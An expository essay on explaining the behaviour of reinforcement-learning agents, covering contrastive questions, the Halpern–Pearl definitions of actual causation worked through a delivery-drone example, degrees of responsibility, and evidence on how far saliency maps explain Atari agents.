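# Explaining the behaviour of learned agents, and the place of actual causation in it

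## Learned agents and the questions people ask about them

A learned agent is a system that acts step by step and whose behaviour comes from training rather than from a programmer's instructions for each situation. Examples include game-playing programs, many robot controllers, and the language models that now search the web and run code for users. Most learned agents choose their actions with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. A person who inspects those settings will not find a reason for any particular action.

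Research in explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) tries to explain why agents that learn from reward act as they do. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, with a 2024 cutoff, and finds that researchers don't agree even on how to sort them. This is partly because "why did it do that?" can be several different questions.

### How a learned agent acts

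Reinforcement learning describes an agent's task as a Markov decision process. Take a drone that delivers parcels. At each step the drone is in some state $s$, which might comprise its position, the charge in its battery and the latest weather report. It takes an action $a$, such as turning north or landing. The world then moves to a new state with certain probabilities,

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t),$$

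and the agent receives a reward $R(s_t, a_t)$, a number that is high when the parcel arrives and low when, say, the drone crashes. "Markov" refers to an assumption about those probabilities: they depend on the present state and action, and the earlier history makes no further difference.

The policy is the agent's rule for acting. It gives the probability of each action in each state,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \Pr(a_t = a \mid s_t = s),$$

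and some policies are deterministic, with a single action for each state. Training looks for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards after a discount for delay. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts for 8.1 today. The value function is the return that an agent can expect on average if it starts in state $s$ and follows its policy from there. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

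$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{i} R_{t+i} \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right].$$

A related quantity, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. Many agents pick the action with the highest $Q$. One can answer any question about why such an agent acted as it did by saying that the action had the highest expected return. That answer may well be true, but it leaves out what about the situation made the return high.

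An agent often lacks access to the full state, as when a drone has a weather report but not the actual weather conditions. The decision process is then partially observable, and the policy has to choose actions based on observations.

Language-model agents fit the same description. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with chatbots trained in the older style, where the model receives one prompt, gives one response and gets one score. That older setup is a decision process with a single step. In an agent, the language model is the policy, and it acts over many steps while seeing only part of its environment. At each step it can write text, which leaves the environment unchanged, or issue a command such as a web search, which brings in new information or changes something. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the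 same vocabulary and also allows for a language model to be part of the environment that the agent acts in.

The one real novelty is that some agents write out reasoning before they act. In the formal set-up of *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the policy receives a goal $g$ and an observation $o$, then produces written reasoning $y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, o)$, and then an action $a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, o, y)$. The same policy produces both, so although the reasoning looks like an explanation of the action, we still have to ask whether it is faithful, that is, true of the process that produced the action.

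### What there is to explain

The drone's operator may want to know about a single action, such as why the drone turned north at the river. She may want to know about the whole policy, because she has to decide whether to let the drone fly in winter. Or she may want to know about an outcome, such as how a parcel came to arrive two hours late. The outcome of an episode depends on the world as well as on the agent. Even if every turn the drone made was sensible, the parcel could still be late because a landing pad was blocked, and an explanation based only on the policy would miss this.

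Saulières sorts the literature along nearly these lines, into explanations of a policy, of a sequence of interactions between agent and environment, and of one action in one situation. Explanations of outcomes belong with the sequences, for which the survey found only 13 works. For single actions, 54 works score how much each feature of the state mattered to the choice, and another 31 describe what the agent could expect to follow from it. The categories overlap a little. A decision tree that imitates the whole policy also yields a rule for each single choice, but Saulières counts it as an explanation of the policy because the readable policy is the main product. An explanation of a single choice, such as one turn at one river, gives very little information about what the policy does in other situations, such as in winter.

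Why-questions are not the most common questions people ask about learned agents. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) presents a dataset of questions that people would ask a robot. The largest category concerns details of what happened during the robot's task, and the next largest concerns what the robot can do. The dataset contains 87 "why did you" questions, which are the ones at issue here because answering them means giving a cause.

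### Why this and not that

People who ask why something happened usually expected something else. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, gives the full form of their question as "Why P rather than Q?" P, the fact, is what happened, and Q, the foil, is what the questioner had in mind instead. The foil often goes unspoken. A question of this form is called a contrastive question.

The foil changes what counts as a good answer. Miller imagines a program that labels a picture as a crow. If someone asks why, the program can reasonably point to the beak, feathers, wings and colour. If she asks why it chose a crow rather than a magpie, most of that list is useless, because magpies have beaks and feathers too. She needs to hear about the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan. Miller traces the idea to the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, who retold a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton.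 When a journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he said it was because that was where the money was. That explains why he robbed banks rather than something else, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything.

The philosopher Dennis Temple denied that contrastive questions are a special kind. He argued that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?", an ordinary why-question about a conjunction. Peter Lipton disagreed, and Miller illustrates the disagreement with a program that classifies small creatures by their legs, wings, eyes and stings. Someone who knows only that a creature has four wings can't give the causes of the label "bee", which also depend on the other features, but can still say why the program chose "bee" rather than "fly", since a fly has two wings. So answering the contrastive question requires less than explaining the conjunction.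 Lipton's rule, the Difference Condition, is that the answer should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q.

Miller distinguishes these questions from those that compare two events that both happened, such as why the drone took one route today and a different one yesterday. The earlier event may have involved an earlier version of the same program, so this is a natural question to ask after an agent has had more training. Some foils are impossible. If the short route was closed, the right answer to "why not the short route?" is that it was closed, and no comparison of causes is needed.

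Researchers have asked contrastive questions about learned agents for some years. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) asks why an agent in the strategy game StarCraft II built supply depots rather than barracks. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) turns the user's foil into a second policy, so that one can compare the expected consequences of the two policies. Answers to such questions may cite either what would follow a choice or what led to it, and this ambiguity is easy to miss. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) asks why a vehicle drove down road A, and answers that any other route would have taken longer. That answer concerns what would have come after the choice, whereas Lipton's condition requires something in the history before it. "Because there was a storm"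 and "because the other route has no shelter" can both be correct replies to the same person, and a method built to find one may never produce the other.

### Models of cause and effect

To say which reply is correct one needs some way of writing down what depends on what. The usual tool is a structural causal model: a set of variables, with one equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. Deng and colleagues use a three-variable example about sailors. Eating fruit ($F$) provides vitamin C ($V$), and vitamin C prevents scurvy ($Z$). With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a simple version of the equations is

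$$F = U_F, \qquad V = \max(F, U_V), \qquad Z = 1 - V.$$

The $U$ terms stand for everything outside the model. $U_F$ is whatever determines whether a sailor eats fruit, and $U_V$ is 1 if the sailor has some other source of the vitamin. The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those that depend directly on it. Here the graph is $F \rightarrow V \rightarrow Z$, so fruit affects scurvy only through the vitamin.

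An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations alone, which differs from observing that value. Suppose half of the sailors eat fruit and, independently, one in five has another source of vitamin C. Then 60% get enough of the vitamin, and about five in six of those ate fruit. If every sailor is instead given a vitamin tablet, the equation for $V$ is replaced with $V = 1$. All of them then have enough, but only half ate fruit, because a tablet doesn't change what anyone ate earlier. The notation $do(V=1)$ distinguishes this intervention from observing $V = 1$.

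A counterfactual concerns one case that has already happened, such as whether this sailor, who has scurvy, would have stayed healthy if he had eaten fruit. The sailor is ill, so $V$ was 0, which means he ate no fruit and had no other source ($U_F = 0$ and $U_V = 0$). We then keep $U_V$ at 0, set $F = 1$ by intervention, and solve the equations again. $V$ becomes 1 and $Z$ becomes 0, so he would have stayed healthy. Nobody can check this by experiment on the same sailor, so we have to rely on the equations being correct.

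A counterfactual can also be read in other ways. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, distinguish "would the student have passed if someone had forced her to attend the class?" from "would she have passed if we had observed her attending?", and they argue that counterfactuals need not involve interventions. The most widely used form of the theory of actual causation relies on counterfactuals that do involve them.

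An agent and its world can be described by a model of this kind. Deng and colleagues treat the state, observation, action and reward at each step as variables, put all the randomness into outside terms like $U_V$, and obtain a structural causal model of the whole decision process. This is always possible in principle, but people seldom know the world's equations in full. The policy is an exception, because anyone who has the network can compute what it would do with any input.

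### What tends to happen and what happened

There are two kinds of causal statement, which ordinary language does not clearly separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) contrasts "Drowsy driving causes crashes" with "The drought caused the famine." The first is a type-level claim, about what tends to cause what, while the second is about the cause of a single event, known as its actual cause. According to *Type and Token Causality*, an introduction for AI researchers, type-level claims look forward and help with prediction (someone who smokes a pack a day is likely to get cancer), while claims about one event look back and matter for blame, safety investigations and explanation.

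Moving from general causal claims to the cause of a particular event takes more than a causal model of that event. *Causal Models*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who each hold a rock near a window that would shatter if either of them threw. Suzy throws, Billy doesn't, and the window shatters. A model of this one episode rightly contains an arrow from Billy's choice to the window, since a throw by Billy would have broken it. But Billy's decision not to throw did not cause the window to shatter. Identifying the actual cause requires a further criterion that uses both the model's equations and what in fact happened, and philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many.

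### A drone takes the longer route

A small case will make it possible to compare the methods. A delivery drone can fly to its destination by a short route or by a longer one that has shelter and a charging pad along the way. Its policy is a neural network, but in this respect the network behaves exactly like a simple rule: take the longer route if the weather service reports a storm ($S = 1$) or if the battery is low ($B = 1$). With $D = 1$ for the longer route,

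$$D = S \lor B.$$

Today the weather service reports a storm and the battery is low. The drone takes the longer route. Its operator, who has the network and the flight log but has never seen the rule, asks why.

She has asked about one action on one day. The type-level claims are easy here: storms make this drone take the longer route, and so do low batteries. But both conditions held today, so we can't yet tell from those claims what caused its choice.

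Three bodies of work could help answer her question. XRL methods start from the agent's own inputs, rewards and behaviour. In a smaller literature, somebody writes down how the drone's world works, as a causal graph or as a logical theory of actions and goals, and derives explanations from that domain knowledge. The theory of actual causation, whose best-known definitions come from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, defines what it is for one thing to have caused another on a particular occasion. The three have had little to do with one another, though one would expect them to be close. The survey by Saulières covers more than 250 papers but lists only five under the heading of a causal lens, and those five use causal models mainly to trace what an action does to later states. Miller did build contrastive explanation on Halpern and Pearl's definition, and *Causal Explanations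 for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) applied the definition to the choices of a policy in a Markov decision process. But *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (2024) still presented itself as introducing actual causality to reinforcement learning. What can the operator learn about her drone from each of these literatures, and why have the people who explain learned agents made so little use of the theory that defines what she is asking for?

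## What makes something an actual cause

The operator could begin by asking what her drone would have done if there had been no storm. Lawyers call this the but-for test, under which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl trace the idea to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on it in 1973. With a causal model, we can run the test the same way we worked out whether the sailor with scurvy would have stayed healthy.

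### Where the but-for test fails

The test gives the wrong answer about the drone. Without the storm, $S$ would be 0 but $B$ would still be 1, so $D$ would be 1. Without the low battery, $B$ would be 0 but $S$ would still be 1, so $D$ would again be 1. Neither condition passes, so by this test neither was a cause of the drone's choice. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, describe the same failure with a forest that burns after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, when either alone would have started the fire.

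Preemption is a subtler problem. Suppose a self-driving car has a learned policy and a backup monitor, a separate program that brakes if the policy doesn't. A pedestrian steps out, the policy brakes, and the car stops. Let $P=1$ if the policy brakes, $M=1$ if the monitor brakes and $C=1$ if the car stops:

$$P = U_P, \qquad M = \lnot P, \qquad C = P \lor M.$$

If the policy hadn't braked, the monitor would have, and the car would have stopped anyway. So the policy's braking fails the but-for test, even though it stopped the car. A good definition has to count the policy's braking as a cause without also counting the monitor's readiness to brake.

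Lewis answered cases like this by counting one event as a cause of another if a chain of events connects them and each event in the chain depends on the one before it. That works for the car. The stop depended on the brake pressure, because if the pressure had failed after the policy gave its command, the monitor would have stayed idle. The pressure in turn depended on the command. But Lewis's definition also counts some events as causes when they aren't. Halpern and Pearl borrow a case in which a patient gets his medicine on Monday, so Tuesday's doctor doesn't give him any, and two doses would have killed him. Monday's dose caused Tuesday's doctor to hold back, and her holding back kept him alive. Yet Monday's dose didn't keep him alive, because the disease was never fatal and without that dose he would have recovered a day later.

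### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for test but let us run it under a contingency, with some of the other variables held at chosen values. For example, the drone's route didn't depend on the storm, but it would have if the battery had been full. It is hard to say which contingencies the test should allow. If it allows all of them, the monitor's presence also counts as a cause of the car's stop, because the stop would have depended on it if the policy hadn't braked.

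The definition is relative to a model $\mathcal{M}$ and a context $u$, which gives the values of the outside terms. We write $(\mathcal{M},u) \models \varphi$ if $\varphi$ is true when we solve the equations in that context, and $[X \leftarrow x']\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ would be true if we set $X$ to $x'$". Then $X = x$, where $X$ may be one variable or several, is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if three conditions hold:

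- AC1. $(\mathcal{M},u) \models X = x$ and $(\mathcal{M},u) \models \varphi$. The cause and the effect both really happened.
- AC2. The effect depends on $X$ under a permitted contingency.
- AC3. $X$ is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2. Without this condition, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire.

The versions of the definition differ in AC2. In the 2005 version, we divide the model's variables into two groups. $Z$ contains $X$ and whatever carries its influence to the effect, and $W$ contains the rest. There must be a way of doing this, and values $x'$ and $w$, such that

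$$\text{(a)}\quad (\mathcal{M},u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w]\,\lnot\varphi,$$

$$\text{(b)}\quad (\mathcal{M},u) \models [X \leftarrow x,\, W' \leftarrow w,\, Z' \leftarrow z^*]\,\varphi \quad \text{for all } W' \subseteq W,\ Z' \subseteq Z,$$

where $z^*$ stands for the values that the variables in $Z$ actually had. Part (a) is the but-for test under the contingency $w$. Part (b) is a check on the contingency. If we put $X$ back to its actual value, the effect must still happen, even if we impose only some of the contingency and even if we return some of the variables in $Z$ to their actual values. The contingency may remove something that hides the influence of $X$, but it must not bring about the change by itself.

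The 2005 version added the words "only some of the contingency". Under the original 2001 version, a man who loaded another man's gun counted as a cause of a prisoner's death even though nobody fired that gun and a third man shot the prisoner.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, replaced both parts with a single requirement. There must be some set of variables $W$, with actual values $w^*$, and some $x'$ such that

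$$(\mathcal{M},u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w^*]\,\lnot\varphi.$$

We may hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. Part (b) then holds automatically, so Halpern drops it.

### The drone and the car under both versions

Under the 2005 version, the storm is an actual cause of the longer route. To show this, we put $B$ in $W$ and set it to 0. With $S=0$, the drone then takes the short route, which satisfies (a). With $S=1$, it takes the longer route whether we keep $B$ at 0 or let it return to 1, which satisfies (b). By the same argument, the low battery is also an actual cause.

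In the 2015 version we may not set $B$ to 0, because the battery really was low. With $B$ at 1, changing $S$ makes no difference, so the storm alone isn't a cause. Changing both variables gives $D=0$ and changing only one doesn't, so the cause is the pair $S=1 \land B=1$. Halpern calls each member of the pair "part of a cause" and says these parts are often what people call causes in everyday speech.

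The 2015 verdict gives more information about the drone's rule than the 2005 verdict does. If the rule had been to take the longer route only when there was a storm and the battery was low, each condition would pass the plain but-for test and be a cause by itself in both versions. The 2005 verdict is therefore the same for either rule, while the 2015 verdict differs. If the operator knows that the pair was the cause, she knows that charging the battery wouldn't have changed today's route.

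In the car example, the 2015 version has us freeze $M$ at 0, its actual value, and set $P$ to 0. Nobody brakes and the car doesn't stop, so the policy's braking was a cause. Holding $M$ at 0 also works in the 2005 version, because the car stops when $P$ is set back to 1.

To check whether the monitor's readiness counts as a cause, we can add a variable $R$ that is 1 if the monitor is switched on, so that $M = R \land \lnot P$. The stop depends on $R$ only if the policy doesn't brake. The 2015 version rules out that contingency because the policy did brake. The 2005 version allows us to set $P$ to 0 for part (a), but part (b) then requires the car to stop with $R=1$, $P=0$ and $M$ returned to its actual value of 0. The car doesn't stop, so the monitor's readiness is not a cause in this version either. Halpern and Hitchcock work through a case with the same equations, about a backup assassin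 ready to poison a drink. They say the backup's readiness could be a cause only if she had actually used her poison.

Halpern and Pearl also adapt the definition to contrastive questions. To ask what caused $\varphi$ rather than a particular alternative $\varphi'$, they replace $\lnot\varphi$ with $\varphi'$ in part (a). In one of their examples, heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. The rain didn't cause the fire, but it caused the fire to happen in June rather than in May.

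### Degrees of responsibility

Even if the storm and the low battery were both causes, each seems less important than it would have been alone. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure this with a score,

$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that we have to move from their actual values before the effect depends on the cause. Anything that isn't a cause scores 0. For the storm we must change one variable, the battery, so $k=1$ and the score is 1/2. Had the battery been full, the storm would have scored 1. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other people must switch sides before any one vote is decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each voter on the winning side scores 1. The scores are not shares of a whole, and in the 11–0 election they add up to 11/6.

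Chockler and Halpern based their score on the 2001 definition. If we used the 2015 definition without further changes, the storm would score 0 because it isn't a cause by itself.

There is some evidence that people think this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which the measure was better than a simple counterfactual model at predicting how people assign responsibility to members of a group.

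The score for the car depends on which imagined situations we allow. Freezing $M$ at 0 keeps it at its actual value, so $k=0$ and the policy's braking scores 1. But this requires us to imagine a strange situation in which the policy doesn't brake and a working monitor fails to respond. Chockler and Halpern consider ruling out such situations. We would then have to switch the monitor off instead, which is one change, and the policy's score would drop to 1/2. A later version, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), makes the score in such cases depend on a ranking function, which orders situations by how surprising they would be.

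Chockler and Halpern define an agent's blame as the responsibility it should have expected to bear, given what it believed before it acted. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. That marksman's responsibility for the death is 1 and everyone else's is 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

### What counts as an explanation

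Someone who asks for an explanation usually knows part of the story already. Halpern and Pearl, in the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, define an explanation relative to a set $K$ of contexts, the ones that the listener considers possible. $X=x$ explains $\varphi$ to her if:

- EX1. $\varphi$ is true in every context in $K$, since she takes for granted that it happened.
- EX2. $X=x$ is enough to cause $\varphi$ in every context in $K$ where $X=x$ is true.
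- EX3. No smaller part of $X$ satisfies EX2.
- EX4. $X=x$ is true in some contexts in $K$ and false in others, so that it would be news to her.

Suppose a mechanic knows the drone's rule but hasn't seen the flight log. She knows that the drone took the longer route, so she considers three contexts possible: a storm only, a low battery only, or both. "There was a storm" is an explanation for her, and so is "the battery was low". If the rule had required both conditions, she could have inferred both from the route, and there would be nothing left to explain.

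The operator is in the opposite position. She has the log, so she already knows about the storm and the battery, but she doesn't know the rule. Halpern and Pearl allow for this by letting an explanation include part of the causal model. In an example they take from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, a Mr. Johansson has lung cancer. Someone who knows that he worked with asbestos needs to hear how asbestos is connected to cancer, while someone who knows about the connection needs to hear where he worked. "Because of the storm" is useful to the operator only because it reveals that the policy responds to storms.

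Most everyday explanations fall short of this standard, so Halpern and Pearl also define partial ones. Suppose we explain Victoria's tan by her trip to the Canary Islands. The trip didn't cause the tan if it was cloudy there and she got the tan at a salon. If the probability, given the tan and the trip, that it was sunny there is 0.9, the trip is a partial explanation with a "goodness" of 0.9.

### The choice of variables

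All of these verdicts are relative to a model, so a different model of the same events can give a different verdict. In a variant of the Suzy and Billy example, both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. A model that records only who threw and whether the bottle shattered has the same form as the drone's rule, so it treats the two children alike. To credit Suzy alone, we need variables for whose rock hit the bottle and an equation under which Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's doesn't. Then Suzy's throw is a cause in both versions and Billy's isn't.

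The same thing can happen inside the drone. Suppose its network responds to the battery only when there is no storm. Let $N = \lnot S \land B$ stand for "low battery and no storm", and let $D = S \lor N$. The drone behaves exactly as before in every combination of weather and battery. But today $N$ was 0. If we hold it at 0 and take away the storm, $D$ becomes 0, so the storm alone was the cause and the low battery wasn't part of one. Halpern makes this argument about the forest fire and thinks it is a good feature of the definition, because including a variable like $N$ shows that we care how the effect came about. I think this is less comfortable for learned agents, because we could watch the drone's choices forever without finding out which model is right. We would have to know something about how the network computes them.

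Halpern and Pearl accept that their verdicts depend on the model and call this "a feature of our model, not a bug". Disagreements about causes then become disagreements about which model better represents the world, which is also what people argue about in court. For example, a lawyer who wants to show that one gunman rather than another killed the victim points to the side on which the bullet entered, and the model needs variables like that one. Halpern and Hitchcock add that once we have chosen suitable variables, there should be an objective fact about which equations hold between them.

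This is a reasonable reply, but it lets a modeller build in the answer she wants. Halpern and Pearl say that using a variable for whether the bottle shattered "as a result of" Suzy's rock "borders on cheating". They then show that Suzy's throw is also the cause in a model that doesn't use this variable and instead has a separate variable for each moment.

The choice of model can greatly change which causes are found. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) uses the 2015 version to compute causes of a network's predictions. In a case study of a US food-assistance programme, ignoring the causal links between the inputs more than doubled the median number of causes, and 14.9% of the causes found that way were spurious under the model that included the links.

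### Too many causes

Even when everyone agrees on the variables, the definition can count something as a cause that most people would reject. In one example, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee. A bodyguard, who doesn't know this, puts in an antidote, and the man drinks the coffee and survives. He survives if the assassin holds back or the bodyguard adds the antidote, which is the same rule as in the drone example. So in the 2005 version the antidote is a cause of his survival, just as the storm is a cause of the longer route. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism. Two stories can have the same equations but different causes, so the equations alone can't settle what the causes are. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already called this a "serious defect" in the definition.

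The usual remedy is to take normality into account. Halpern and Hitchcock rank possible situations by how normal they are, and a contingency counts only if the situation it leads to is at least as normal as what actually happened. The antidote no longer counts as a cause, because a poisoned coffee is less normal than an unpoisoned one. The storm is still a cause, since a clear day and a charged battery are normal for a drone.

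The 2015 version solves some of these problems without normality. The antidote isn't a cause by itself, only part of one, together with the assassin's change of heart. The 2015 version also handles elections better. If a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, the two people who voted for the loser are not causes of the victory. Under the 2005 version, they become causes if the ballot includes a third candidate, even one who gets no votes.

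Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately leave open who decides what is normal. People who agree on all the facts still disagree about whether a neighbour who failed to water some flowers caused them to die, and different normality rankings would explain the disagreement. But a ranking can also remove verdicts we wanted to keep. In the original model of the car, the policy's braking counts as a cause of the stop because of a situation in which the monitor fails to respond. If that situation is less normal than what happened, the braking no longer counts as a cause. Anyone who applies normality to a learned agent therefore has to defend a ranking as well as a model.

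Normality doesn't guarantee a single answer either. Strobel and colleagues, who did not use normality, found more than one minimal cause in 68.7% of their test instances. An explanation still needs a way to select which cause to mention, and *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) lists relevance and contrast among the things the standard definition leaves out.

### Rival definitions

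Halpern's versions of the definition sometimes give different answers. In one example, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and company B dumps 60, when 80 would be enough to kill the fish. In the 2015 version, only A is a cause. In the 2005 version, B is also a cause if A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if A's only options were 0 and 100. Halpern says that the right answer isn't clear, and that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. All three versions count whatever passes the plain but-for test as a cause, so the cases where they differ involve some kind of redundancy or backup.

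An older tradition starts from regularity instead of counterfactuals. On this view, a cause belongs to a set of conditions that is always followed by the effect. The legal scholar Richard Wright turned this into the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. The storm and the low battery both pass, because each was sufficient by itself for the longer route. Halpern gave a formal definition based on this test and proved that it agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition under certain conditions, which hold in all of Halpern and Pearl's own examples.

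What counts as a cause then depends on what "sufficient" means. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) calls a condition weakly sufficient if it guarantees the effect as long as nobody interferes with anything else, and directly sufficient if it guarantees the effect whatever values the other variables take. In the car example, having the monitor switched on is weakly sufficient for the stop, since either the policy or the monitor will brake. A regularity theory that used weak sufficiency would therefore count the monitor as a cause of a stop it had no part in. Only the policy's braking is directly sufficient, because someone could disable the monitor's brakes.

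But direct sufficiency is often too strict. Beckers imagines a bank that grants loans on the basis of income and savings. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 will have enough savings to get a loan, but not if, on hearing this, he spends 20,000 of the deposit. Beckers's own notion, strong sufficiency, therefore specifies which variables people must leave alone for the guarantee to hold. He defines an actual cause, roughly, as part of a good sufficient explanation for which some other value would not have made the explanation any better. This definition makes the link to action explicit, unlike Halpern and Pearl's. Other rival definitions include some for histories of actions, such as the one Liu and Belle (2025) propose in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*.

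### Chance

Many policies choose their actions at random. Halpern and Pearl's equations are deterministic, so the randomness goes into the context. If the policy brakes with probability 0.9, $U_P$ stands for the result of the random draw. Once we know that result, we can apply the definition as before. If we don't, we can still calculate the probability that something was a cause. Beckers suggests the same approach for his definitions, with extra outside variables and a probability distribution over them. *Structure-Based Causes and Explanations in the Independent Choice Logic* (Finzi and Lukasiewicz, 2012) uses a similar translation to bring Halpern and Pearl's notions of cause and explanation to a logic with probabilities and explicit actions. The approach suits software because a program can record its random draws.

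It suits the physical world less well, where there may be no record of what decided the outcome. The philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn has extended the 2005 definition to such cases by asking whether the cause raised the probability of the effect under a suitable contingency. The contingency is essential because a cause can lower the overall probability of its effect. Suppose that the policy's braking stops the car 95% of the time and that the monitor, which has better brakes, would stop it 99% of the time. By braking first, the policy lowers the chance of a stop from 99% to 95%. But if we hold the monitor at "not braking", which is what it actually did, the policy's braking raises the chance from 0 to 95%, so it counts as a cause when the car stops.

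## Explanations from inputs, rewards and simplified copies of the policy

The drone's operator needs equations to use any of these definitions, but she has only a network and a flight log. Most XRL methods suit her because they don't need a causal model of the drone's world. They use the network's inputs and outputs and the rewards it learned from. If she tries several of them on today's flight, she will get different answers, mostly because the methods are designed to answer different questions.

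### Changing one input at a time

A simple way to find out what mattered to an agent is to change part of its input and see how much the output changes. For agents that play video games from the screen image, researchers usually display the result as a saliency map, a heat map in which the regions that mattered most are brightest. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur one small region at a time. The altered frame is

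$$\Phi(I, i, j) = I \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A(I) \odot M_{ij},$$

where $I$ is the original frame, $A(I)$ is a blurred copy of it, $M_{ij}$ is a mask that picks out the area around pixel $(i,j)$, and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. They run the network on both frames and give the region the score

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(\Phi(I,i,j)) \rVert^2,$$

where $\pi_u$ stands for the raw scores that the network assigns to the actions before it turns them into probabilities. Doing this for every fifth pixel produces the map. They blur the region because a grey square would add new edges and colours, which might change the output by themselves.

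Anyone who can run the network and read its raw scores can make such a map. Gradient methods, which are older, instead calculate how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each pixel. They require access to the network's internal settings, and the changes they identify may have no physical meaning.

Greydanus and colleagues tested their method on agents for which they knew the right answer. They trained some agents to imitate an expert player and put "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that encoded the expert's most likely move. Control agents got random hint pixels. All the agents scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games tested. The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, a game in which the player knocks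 out bricks by bouncing a ball off a paddle. Without the maps, 11 students said the control agent had the more robust strategy. With the maps, 18 did. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may have come from watching the agents a second time.

If the operator changes one of her drone's inputs at a time, she is applying the but-for test. The storm and the low battery each score zero, because changing either one alone leaves the action the same. She would be wrong to conclude that the network ignores the weather and the battery. The network's raw scores for the actions might help more, since they could change even when the action doesn't. They would indicate how strongly the network favoured the longer route, which is useful but doesn't answer her question.

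### Testing the stories people tell from saliency maps

People usually infer more from a saliency map than which regions mattered. For example, Greydanus and colleagues noticed that when their Pong agent lined up a winning shot, the map was bright around the agent's paddle and not around the ball. They inferred that the agent was exploiting an opponent that always moved in the same way.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how often researchers test such inferences. In 11 of the 90 papers they searched, they found 46 claims about agents that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with more direct experimental evidence. Some of the claims were hard to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

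They then tested three explanations. Blurring pixels produces an image that the game could never have generated, so they changed the game's state instead. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which a researcher can move the bricks or reset the score and let the program draw the new screen.

The best-known of the three explanations is that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels. Strong agents often break a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it, and the tunnel is bright on the saliency map. If the explanation is right, a tunnel somewhere else should be bright too. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and the tunnel dimmed when it moved left and brightened when it moved right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, didn't restore the original pattern. The agent may still have learned something about tunnels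 in one place, but the map was no evidence that it had learned to aim at tunnels in general.

The second case came from Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, where the saliency map often showed the displayed score as brightly as the player's figure. Perhaps the agent was using the score to track its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues intervened on the displayed score in four ways, such as fixing it or setting it to random numbers, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The agent's rewards changed by different amounts, typically because it died early, while the score's brightness in the map hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and was statistically significant for only one of the four interventions. The score therefore affected how the agent played, but the map gave almost no indication of how.

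In the third case, enemies in Amidar seemed brighter when they were close to the player, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger. Over 1,000 frames, distance and brightness were at most weakly related, and the direction of the relationship varied between enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, distance from the player had no significant effect on the brightness of any of the five.

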